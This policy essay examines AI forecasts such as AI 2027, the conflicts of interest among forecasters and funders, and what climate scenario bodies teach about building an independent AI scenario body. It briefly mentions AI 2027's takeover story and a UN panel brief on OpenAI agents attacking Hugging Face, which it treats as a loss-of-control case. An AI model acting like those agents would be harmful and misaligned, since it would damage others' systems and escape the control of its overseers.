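If the threat of lawsuits makes AI developers' forecasts vaguer, officials will rely more on forecasts from outside the companies. The best known is AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI might overtake people, which Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released in April 2025. The project sells no AI, but outside forecasters have often worked for a developer, taken money from people who invested in one, or relied on developers for their evidence.

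### How the authors wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which an American company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has AI far more capable than any person. It has two endings, one in which the race with China continues and a more hopeful one in which the company slows down.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen founded an advocacy group for AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

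Kokotajlo described how AI 2027 was written to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Five people worked roughly full-time for more than six months. They wrote one period at a time, and when they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games and took ideas from the results. More than 100 people commented on a draft. Kokotajlo had also written an unpublished scenario at OpenAI. While writing it, he realised that companies a few months behind the leader would have an interest in raising safety concerns and calling for regulation.

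AI 2027 was its authors' "best guess", and their stated goal was accuracy, so it is a forecast as well as a scenario. But 2027 was only their single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 70% chance that 2027 will end without human-level AI, and the median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%) falls in 2029.

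Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 when *AI 2027* was published. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered, "Sort of no." The team added a note about this to the scenario's website in November 2025, seven months after many readers had taken the year in the title literally.

### Officials and the single story

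Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. The scenario depicts him winning the 2028 presidential election, though Kokotajlo told Sun that this was a guess. Nothing suggests that AI 2027 changed a particular US policy, but it helped make Kokotajlo prominent enough to testify to the Senate in 2026.

Congressional staff have also taken part in the AI Futures Project's four-hour exercise, which the team has run more than 30 times. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. The team chose this date because it finds later events too hard to predict. Starting there means that staff who doubt the forecast have to play as though much of it has already come true.

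Several critics objected to the format itself. As jasmi.news summarises them, Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that AI 2027 hides how much choice people still have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Ben Recht thought such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy. A LessWrong user called titotal found errors in the underlying model and said the story gave a false impression of certainty.

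Kokotajlo accepts part of this. He told Sun that the probability of exactly this story is "extremely small", because every added detail makes it less likely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely to follow from the one before, has only an 11% chance of coming true. He thinks the remedy is more stories, so the project offered $2,500 for good alternatives. It received about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. AI 2027 may dominate partly because few other people can spend half a year writing an alternative.

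AI 2027's two endings don't fix the problem, because both start from roughly the same premises and AI automates research in each. Neither covers the possibility that progress stalls.

### How the forecast has changed

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on measurable things, such as test scores and computing power, had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, the same events would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

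The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, as OpenAI did with its research intern, but it gave outsiders more to check. It had published dated predictions in advance, and it released a spreadsheet of every result. Averaging the results differently would have given 75% or 84%, and the team explained why it preferred the less flattering figure. In July 2026, with more data, it raised its estimate to about 75%.

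Their forecasts then moved earlier.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | 2027 | 2027 |

The November milestone is harder than the earlier one, so the forecasts moved by even more than the difference between the dates. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained that AI had improved at coding faster than the team had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly.

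The main reason for the large change in November was METR's assessment of Anthropic. The pace had risen to 1.9 times the historical rate, and METR attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI. That share is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

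They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes. The evidence came from Anthropic, which is a bigger problem for an official who wants an independent view. Anyone who counted Anthropic, METR and the AI Futures Project as three sources would be counting one set of company records three times. In April, the AI Futures Project had also given a little weight to the expectations of researchers at AI companies.

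The authors have an interest in how officials respond. They said in 2025 that AI 2027 was not a recommendation, but the November post said it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow AI development. An early date strengthens the case for doing so. The National Academies' definition of a conflict of interest covers more than money, and a forecaster who campaigns for a policy can favour the forecast that supports it.

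### Shares, donors and contracts

Former employees can have a large financial stake in the companies they write about. Keegan reports in *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each* that more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold shares in a single October sale. Roytburg (2026) interviewed a researcher named Ho, who had just left OpenAI to start a company and called his locked-up OpenAI shares a "huge proportion of my net worth". A forecaster in that position would lose money by persuading governments to restrict OpenAI.

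Kokotajlo, however, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, with about $2 million in shares at stake, according to TIME. His refusal is strong evidence that money does not decide what he says, but it does not show whether his dates are right. The project's staff page lists his work at OpenAI but not whether he still owns shares in the company.

One of the project's donors also has ties to Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, including $500,000 that depended on donations from others. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He led Anthropic's first funding round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), and Anthropic listed him as an investor in its second.

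Tallinn's grants do not seem intended to protect that investment, since the same round included $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to advanced AI. The more practical concern is that the round also funded METR, GovAI, a RAND centre and the forecasting site Metaculus, so an official who consulted all of them for a range of views would hear from groups that share a donor.

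Jonas Vollmer, who runs operations at the AI Futures Project, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, a venture fund and foundation. The project's website discloses this, but its staff page does not mention that Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two rounds, as EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* records. An outsider would have trouble finding the link in reports from the time, because the fund was then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It was later called Polaris Ventures before taking its current name, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The disclosure is honest, but readers have to research the fund themselves to learn about its investment in Anthropic.

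Epoch AI, whose estimates of Chinese computing power support part of Anthropic's case for chip controls, makes this much easier. Its *Funders* names every donor of $70,000 or more, lists paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and says the group invests some of its funds in AI and chip companies. It gives amounts for nearly all the donations but none for the contracts, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch AI's income comes from developers.

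One of those contracts was for a forecast, Epoch AI's September 2025 report on what AI might be like in 2030. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, which is probably the "Joint report" on the list. Epoch AI says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on such work. The report doesn't read like an advertisement, and on mathematics, at least, it was too cautious. It predicted that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, but in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified.

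Epoch AI depends far more on one donor, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, than on any developer. Coefficient supplied about $48 million of the $50 million in donations for which the donor list gives amounts. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

Much more money of this kind may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in March 2026 that the pledge would be worth about $38 billion if the company listed at its valuation at the time. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* expects Coefficient to distribute a large share of the new wealth from AI companies. The budgets of groups that check developers' forecasts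 could then rise and fall with developers' share prices.

METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. This rule wouldn't exclude Tallinn, who is an investor, not an executive. Transformer, which reports on these conflicts of interest, has a similar one, since it discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, has bet on his forecast. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, argued that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He started an investment fund with the same name and talked about it openly. US rules require a fund of its size to report its holdings of listed American shares every quarter, so outsiders can see some of its bets.

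A forecaster who buys shares based on his forecast has a reason to get it right, which most pundits lack. He also gains from persuading other investors, because his shares may rise as soon as they believe him, years before anyone knows whether he was correct. Aschenbrenner has given Epoch AI $200,000 for a pilot of a new AI test.

### Five scenarios for European policymakers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, tried to avoid telling a single story in *The future of AI*. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, depend on whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or levels off, and whether one dominant developer controls advanced AI or several compete. In one scenario, called Plateau, AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow jobs.

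The centre took ideas from Shell, the IPCC and an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. It began with 25 factors that could affect the future of AI and cut them to nine, such as whether a binding international safety agreement exists. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. Its staff discarded those they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest.

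Discarding combinations takes as much judgement as writing a single story, although the Centre for Future Generations explains its reasons. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The centre left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these plausible but thought that misuse mattered more for policy. Someone deciding whether to restrict such models would want to see both outcomes, just as readers of Anthropic's 2028 paper needed the futures in which chip controls fail. The centre had no product to protect, so forecasters can also leave out plausible futures because they want to be useful.

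The centre's work is not entirely separate from AI 2027 either. The centre's team exchanged informal feedback with the AI Futures Project, and AI 2027 thanks Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the RAND Europe study of AGI with the centre, among its reviewers. It also thanks Yoshua Bengio, whom the European Commission cited in support of von der Leyen's date, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, so a reviewer did not have to agree with the scenario.

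The Plateau scenario looked badly wrong by late 2026. In it, progress has flattened by then because developers have run short of data and investment. The centre never predicted this, so it isn't a failed forecast. An official who had read all five scenarios in 2025 would also have considered faster progress. But the centre's summary did include a forecast, without a probability, that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

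### Who has been right so far

The clearest test of disinterested forecasters is a long tournament on risks to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters' median estimate was 2.3% and the specialists' was 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

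| Forecast | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters (2.3%) and specialists (8.6%), 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Not true of the industry as a whole by September 2025 |
| "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Partly met by December 2026 |
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | AI 2027 authors, April 2025 | 74.5% |
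| Best score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025 | Respondents to a forecasting survey, 2025 | 81% |
| OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year by late 2025 | AI 2027 authors, April 2025 | About $20 billion |
| AI speeds up AI research 1.7 times by November 2026 | Kokotajlo's model (under 4%), August 2026 | Happened, on METR's estimate |

No group's forecasts were consistently the most accurate. Amodei's forecast for coding was too early, but he was much closer than his academic critics on what AI could do by late 2026. AI 2027 overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in the summer of 2026. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated AI's coding ability but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

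The olympiad result shows that people with nothing to sell can badly underestimate AI progress, an error that makes governments complacent. It doesn't show that they were biased, because an event that a good forecaster puts at 2.3% should still happen about once in 43 times. The outcome favours the specialists' estimate over the superforecasters' by a factor of less than four, which is modest evidence from a single question.

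An official can learn little about a forecaster's bias from a handful of results. If two forecasters give each of their predictions a 70% chance, an honest one's might come true 70% of the time and a biased one's only half the time. The honest forecaster would then have a 53% chance of getting at least four of five predictions right, and the biased one would still have a 19% chance. An official would need about 40 predictions on unrelated questions to have a good chance of telling them apart. Xie and Zhou had more than 8,000 studies when they measured sponsorship bias in medicine.

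AI forecasts also tend to be right or wrong together, because most of them depend on how fast the models improve. A year of rapid progress makes all the optimistic forecasters look right at once. Readers would have marked down the AI 2027 forecasters in February 2026 and might have marked them up in November, based on what amounts to two observations of the same trend.

Even a long record would leave the cause of any bias unclear. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join a developer, buy its shares or start a fund like Aschenbrenner's. If developers' staff forecast earlier dates than academics do, owning shares may have influenced their forecasts, or they may have acquired the shares because they already expected fast progress. In the drug studies, researchers could at least compare two models of the same medicine. For AI, they would need to know what the same person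 would have predicted without a financial stake.

An official can learn something about forecasters' motives from how they revise their predictions, even before the outcome is known. Between April 2025 and early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, although this invited ridicule and weakened the case for the urgent action they wanted. They then moved the dates earlier, and they gave their reasons each time. This makes it less likely that they chose their dates to suit a campaign, though it is too early to say whether 2027 was right.

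## Independent scenario bodies and other remedies

Forecasters outside the AI companies, such as the AI Futures Project, still depend on private donors and on evidence that developers choose to share. Governments planning for climate change get scenarios from universities, an intergovernmental agency and a network of central banks, none of which sells energy. Each of these sources has also had a serious problem that anyone designing a similar body for AI would want to avoid.

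### Academic climate scenarios

The IPCC commissioned its own scenarios until 2000. Modelling teams at universities and research institutes now write them, mostly on research grants, and the IPCC assesses what they publish. Governments pay for the IPCC, elect its leaders and nominate its authors, but they don't appoint the modellers. In May 2026, after some journalists attributed a new set of scenarios to the IPCC, it had to explain that they came from the wider research community.

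The weakness of this arrangement is that it is slow. The previous set dated from 2016 and took ten years to replace. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modelling groups, the highest emissions in the new set are lower than before, and even the lowest-emission scenario no longer stays below 1.5°C. Officials who used the old set in the early 2020s were therefore planning with a worst case that modellers have since lowered and a best case that was becoming unattainable. If AI scenarios had followed the same schedule, the set in use when ChatGPT was released would have been six years old.

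A small group of people also does much of the work. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke, a critic of the process, counted 64 participants in the latest round and found that 21 had co-written at least one of the papers behind the earlier sets. Two of the three co-chairs had co-written all three papers. Pielke also points to the outsized role of two institutes, IIASA in Austria and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. Some overlap is natural because few people can do this work, and two-thirds of the participants had written none of the earlier papers. But a mistaken assumption could survive several rounds if the same people keep reviewing it.

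The IPCC's leadership told governments that it would not rely on a single scenario database for its next assessment, because it wanted to allow for differences in approach (IPCC).

### The International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) belongs to its member governments. Energy ministers or their representatives sit on its governing board, which appoints the executive director every four years and approves the budget every two, according to the IEA's *Structure*. The agency's own staff build the scenarios. Companies advise it through separate boards on oil, coal and renewables, and "other energy stakeholders" can contribute money if the governing board agrees. The IEA is therefore independent of any one company, but it has ties to industry and is not independent of its members.

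In 2020 the IEA dropped its Current Policies scenario, which assumed that governments would add no policies to those already in force. Campaigners had complained that it understated the growth of renewable energy. The remaining scenarios later showed fossil fuel use peaking before 2030, which the oil industry and the Trump administration disputed. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the projection "total nonsense" and said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw its support.

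Four months later the IEA brought the scenario back. In this scenario, oil demand rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050, according to *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025), a *Financial Times* report in The Irish Times. In the Stated Policies scenario, which also counts policies that governments have proposed, demand peaks at 102 million by 2030.

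The IEA denied that US pressure was the reason and said its members had expressed interest in having several scenarios. Carbon Brief's *IEA* presents the revival as a response to the pressure. The timing supports Carbon Brief, though a US House committee had asked for the scenario a year earlier, before Wright took office. Whatever the motive, the revival gave readers a useful scenario they had lacked, because governments do sometimes abandon their plans. The scenario's removal in 2020 had also followed outside pressure, from the opposite side.

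Wright's next demand was more harmful because meeting it would mean dropping a scenario. In February 2026 he gave the IEA a year to abandon its support for net-zero goals or risk losing the United States as a member, according to Reuters' *US gives IEA one-year deadline to drop net zero focus* (2026). E&E News' *A quiet climate retreat at IEA* reported that the agency's ministerial meeting that week ended without the customary joint declaration. The IEA has not given way so far, and Evans (2026), in *IEA*, found the net-zero scenario still in that year's outlook, beside the other two. Brecha and colleagues tested six scenarios against the Paris Agreement, and only an earlier version of the net-zero scenario passed, so removing it would have left readers without the strictest of the official pathways.

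The United States' financial leverage over the IEA is hard to measure. Reuters puts US dues at about $6 million of a $22 million budget, or 27%, while The Irish Times gives the US share as 14%. The IEA reports an overall operational budget of €77.9 million for 2024, and $6 million (about €5.1 million) would be less than 7% of that. The agency could probably survive the loss of the money, but if the United States withdrew, it would also lose the world's largest oil producer as a member.

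### The central banks' climate scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, which use its scenarios to test whether banks could withstand climate change and climate policy. The Bank of France provides its secretariat. Research institutes, including the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, build the scenarios, partly with grants from charitable foundations.

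The NGFS adopted a new damage function for its 2024 scenarios. The function, which converts changes in temperature and rainfall into lost economic output, came from a paper that three PIK researchers published in *Nature* that year. In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the paper. One showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. The other concerned the paper's treatment of neighbouring regions, which share weather and trade and so provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated regions would. An analysis that ignores this overstates the certainty of its estimate.

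The researchers broadly agreed with both criticisms. They said in a PIK statement (2025) that the changes were too substantial for a correction, and *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Their revision lowered the estimated loss in global income from 19% to 17%, according to Fox News. Retraction Watch reported that they plan to submit the new version for peer review.

NGFS (2025) told users on the day of the retraction which figures it affected. The estimates of gradual economic damage from warming depended on the paper, but the short-term scenarios and most of the climate policy results did not. In an earlier notice, NGFS had told users that the researchers' revision had "limited impacts on results", although the revision had not yet been peer-reviewed. NGFS promised a new method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, so for about a year banks would have damage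 estimates based on the retracted paper.

The researchers had nothing to sell, but they still made the mistake. Outsiders could find it because they could rerun the analysis, which they can't do with a forecast that rests on a developer's private records. The NGFS could still have been more careful, because it used a striking new result within months of publication, from an institute that was also helping to build its scenarios. It has since set up an independent scientific advisory committee.

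| | Who pays | Who appoints | Who builds the scenarios | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenarios assessed by the IPCC** | Research funders | The research community | Universities and institutes | A new set took ten years |
| **IEA** | Member governments, plus voluntary contributions | A board of energy ministers | IEA staff | A member threatened to leave over the choice of scenarios |
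| **NGFS** | Central banks and foundations | Central banks and supervisors | Research institutes | Damage estimates relied on a study later retracted |

### Bodies that assess AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region, serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The panel cannot compel a company to hand over its records.

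The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* within four months, on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights, and its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's abilities. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

The UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Over two years, the slower rate would multiply complexity by about 11 and the faster rate by 64. A ministry planning for 2028 would need somebody to describe both outcomes, as well as one in which the trend breaks.

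In September the panel came closer to doing this. Its brief on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), separated what had happened from "possible future trajectories" and considered how the same causes could do more damage in more capable systems. The brief emphasised that it was not predicting a severe loss of control. It is in effect a threat scenario, and it starts with an accident inside a developer's own tests, a possibility that Anthropic's April 2026 scenario had left out.

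An independent panel can still describe AI in a slanted way. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. Salvaggio traces the wording through definitions by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU. The definition is a small part of the panel's long report, in which the panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". But the objection matters because authors who treat AI as something that simply arrives are unlikely to write scenarios in which companies build less of it.

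The panel also needs governments to accept its work. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies decline if they lose either their scientific credibility or their political legitimacy. The IEA's dispute with Washington shows how hard it can be to keep both.

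Three other kinds of public body do related work.

| Body | Who runs it | Access to company records | Does it write scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed through the General Assembly | No power to demand them | Only in part, in its brief on the Hugging Face attack |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts under Yoshua Bengio, with a panel nominated by governments | No power to demand them | No, it mainly reviews published research |
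| OECD | Member governments | No power to demand them | Yes, four for the period to 2030 |
| British and American AI institutes | National governments | Developers share models by agreement | No, they mainly test models |

The OECD's 2026 scenarios are the closest equivalent to the IEA's work on energy. In the four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates, so they include the slow futures that Anthropic's *2028* and AI 2027 leave out. However, the OECD has to work mostly from what developers and outside researchers publish, so it would struggle to detect an acceleration under way inside a company.

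The same people also appear in several of these efforts. Bengio reviewed AI 2027, was one of the European Commission's sources for von der Leyen's date, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and co-chairs the UN panel. He is one of many people involved in each, and they consult him for his expertise, but the four efforts don't provide fully separate opinions.

### What RAND recommends

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed methods for forecasting human-level AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 report for the research organisation RAND. They found that a single team or person typically builds each influential model and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. Volunteers have done much of this checking. For example, the LessWrong user titotal found errors in the model behind AI 2027.

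They want permanent institutions to do this work, "independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting". They suggest four tasks:

1. **Replication.** Other researchers would rebuild the best-known models and change their assumptions to see which ones drive the answer. One candidate is Biological Anchors, which estimates when companies could afford enough computing power for human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain. Estimates of the brain's own computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude.
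2. **Competing models.** If models with different structures give similar dates, the agreement means more than it does when they share one design.
3. **Red-teaming.** A separate group would try to break a forecast by describing plausible circumstances in which it fails.
4. **A common record of assumptions.** Readers could then see why two forecasts differ.

The review also recommends spreading the work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that the work would continue if one of them lost its funding or independence. An institution like the IEA, which depends on a single board, lacks this protection.

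RAND disclosed that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. This reliance on the developers' products is odd in a review that recommends independence from them. The review shows no sign that the models biased it in their makers' favour, since its recommendations would mean more scrutiny of those companies and more requests for their data.

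Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that most of what they propose would come too late to matter if human-level AI arrives within a few years. They still think the plan is worthwhile, because building forecasting institutions that prove unnecessary would be a much smaller mistake than needing them and not having them.

### Cheaper remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it works best before people rely on a figure. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not know this, and Sarma and colleagues note that it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Even with prompt disclosure, readers learn only that a forecast might be biased, and they still have to work out whether it is and by how much.

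Outside review can help officials judge a company's forecast. Reviewers at NICE, England's drug agency, often changed the committees' draft decisions by rerunning a company's model with other assumptions. That is possible only when there is a model to rerun, and Amodei gave his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear in an interview, without a calculation for reviewers to test. Officials could require a calculation whenever a company uses a forecast to support a request for money, permits or a change in the law. Companies might then put fewer numbers in their requests, but officials would at least know that they had been given an opinion.

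Rival scenarios can cover futures that a developer's scenarios leave out, which neither disclosure nor a corrected model would add. A government could commission them from two or three teams for far less than a permanent body would cost. The teams should not see each other's drafts, and they should use different evidence where possible. Otherwise they may all write different stories based on the same developer's figures.

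Some questions can't be answered without a company's own records, especially how much of its research AI now does. Sarma and colleagues point out that most evidence on this comes from staff at the leading companies, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. They propose that developers log data such as the number of experiments agents run and the share of code agents write, in a common format, so that the companies could later share it securely with regulators. Voluntary schemes tend not to include such records. OpenAI's grants for outside economists, for example, offer credits for using its models but don't promise access to its usage data.

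Giving inspectors a legal right to the data would prevent a company from choosing what outsiders see. But the records would interest competitors, foreign spies and share traders, so the inspectors would need secure premises and a ban on trading AI shares, and some of their evidence would have to stay secret. Secret evidence is already a drawback of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Inspectors could reduce the problem by publishing their method and conclusion, saying how much of the conclusion depends on secret evidence, and letting a second team with the same access check it.

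Financial commitments, like those Ohio required from data centre companies, work without any of this access. But they suit forecasts of what a company will itself buy or build, not forecasts of wider outcomes such as the unemployment rate.

### Scoring forecasts

Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be accurate even when nobody can inspect their records. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer puts the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 80% and an outsider puts it at 30%. If it arrives by then, the developer scores 0.04 and the outsider 0.49. If it does not, the developer scores 0.64 and the outsider 0.09.

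| | Developer (80%) | Outsider (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 | (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 |
| The event does not happen | (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 | (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 |

The developer scores much better than the outsider if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the developer's average score is 0.64 − 0.6*p* and the outsider's is 0.09 + 0.4*p*, where lower is better. The developer therefore does better on average only if *p* is above 55%.

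This method rewards honesty because forecasters get their best (lowest) average score by stating the probability they believe. Exaggerating raises that score by the square of the gap between the stated and believed probabilities. If a developer believes 55% but announces 80%, its average score rises by 0.25², or about 0.06, from about 0.25 to about 0.31.

Scoring deters large exaggerations better than small ones. Raising a forecast from 35% to 45% worsens the score by only 0.01 on average, yet it would change the decision on a programme that breaks even at 40%. A company that wants a contract may accept a slightly worse score to get it. Outside review is more useful in these close cases, because a reviewer can examine the assumption that moved the forecast past the break-even point.

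Forecasters can also improve their scores by answering only easy questions, so they should all answer the same ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, soon enough for the results to be useful. They cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and professional forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had improved, but the professional forecasters' estimates were still too low. This is a reason to include developers' staff in such tournaments rather than rely on neutral outsiders alone.

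Forecasters who do well on short-term questions, such as next year's test scores, may still be badly wrong about long-term ones, such as employment in 2035. Documents without probabilities, such as Anthropic's *2028* or von der Leyen's speech, also can't be scored. Governments could fix part of this by asking for a probability and a precise definition whenever they cite a forecast of their own.

### When an independent body is worth its cost

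An audit is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. The programme that breaks even at 40% would gain €40 million on average if the developer's estimate of 80% is right, and lose €10 million on average if the outsider's estimate of 30% is right. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, an audit that reliably identified the correct one would be worth up to €5 million.

Real auditors make mistakes. If the auditor picks the right estimate with probability *q* and officials follow the advice, the average gain in millions of euros is

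½ × 40*q* − ½ × 10(1 − *q*) = 25*q* − 5.

At *q* = 0.8 this comes to €15 million, the same amount officials could have expected to gain without the audit. An auditor who is right 80% of the time is therefore worth nothing here, because going ahead was already worthwhile on average and the advice would sometimes stop a good programme. At 90% the audit would be worth €2.5 million.

An auditor is more useful when the decision is close. If the developer's estimate were 50% instead of 80%, the average of the two estimates would equal the break-even point of 40%, and going ahead would gain nothing on average. Any auditor better than a coin toss would then help, and one who was right 80% of the time would be worth €3 million.

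An independent body should therefore concentrate on close decisions and ignore famous forecasts that would not change what a government does. Auditing the forecasts behind a new power station or an expensive data centre would be a better use of its time than checking the date in von der Leyen's budget speech. A large programme of public spending could justify a substantial staff, since an audit is worth more when more money is at stake and several governments could share the cost.

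### Designing a body for AI

An independent scenario body would write several scenarios for governments to plan with, and it would review the developers' forecasts that officials want to rely on. It should leave policy to the governments, because if it gave policy advice, it would have an interest in forecasts that support that advice.

People who have never worked for a developer know less about what is coming, which is a serious objection to an independent body but one that is easy to overstate. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive, so inside knowledge evidently doesn't settle the question. A legal right to see company records would give outsiders some of the information they lack, and the body could question developers' staff without letting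 them vote on its conclusions. Barbara Mintzes proposed a similar rule for experts with industry ties at the World Health Organization. Former employees could join the body if they had sold their shares.

A slow panel would be of little use in a field where Kokotajlo's forecast can move by about two years within one year. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. The UN panel published a brief about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so official experts can work faster than climate modellers usually do. But moving quickly is also risky, because new findings can turn out to be wrong. The NGFS adopted a new study that was later retracted. The body could publish short updates every few months and label each important figure as either provisional or independently reproduced. Users would then know which figures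 might change, and a retraction would do less damage.

Governments have interests of their own. A president may want forecasts to give an early date to justify spending, or a late one to avoid regulation, and a state that owns shares in AI companies would gain from optimistic forecasts. Spreading the cost among many countries and fixing the budget for five years at a time would weaken a threat like the one Wright made to the IEA, but would not remove it, because a powerful member may have stronger leverage than money. Many of the leading developers are American, so the US government could do more harm by blocking access to their records than by withholding its dues. Other countries could require developers to provide the data as a condition of selling there, but some developers would probably fight this in court.

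Official scenarios can also narrow people's thinking as much as a company's do. More than a hundred central banks had access to the same flawed damage estimates because they shared one supplier. A widely used forecast can even cause what it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, and chipmakers used it to plan their investments. Gordon Moore, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If governments all planned around one official scenario of rapid AI progress, they might fund the power stations and data centres that brought it about.

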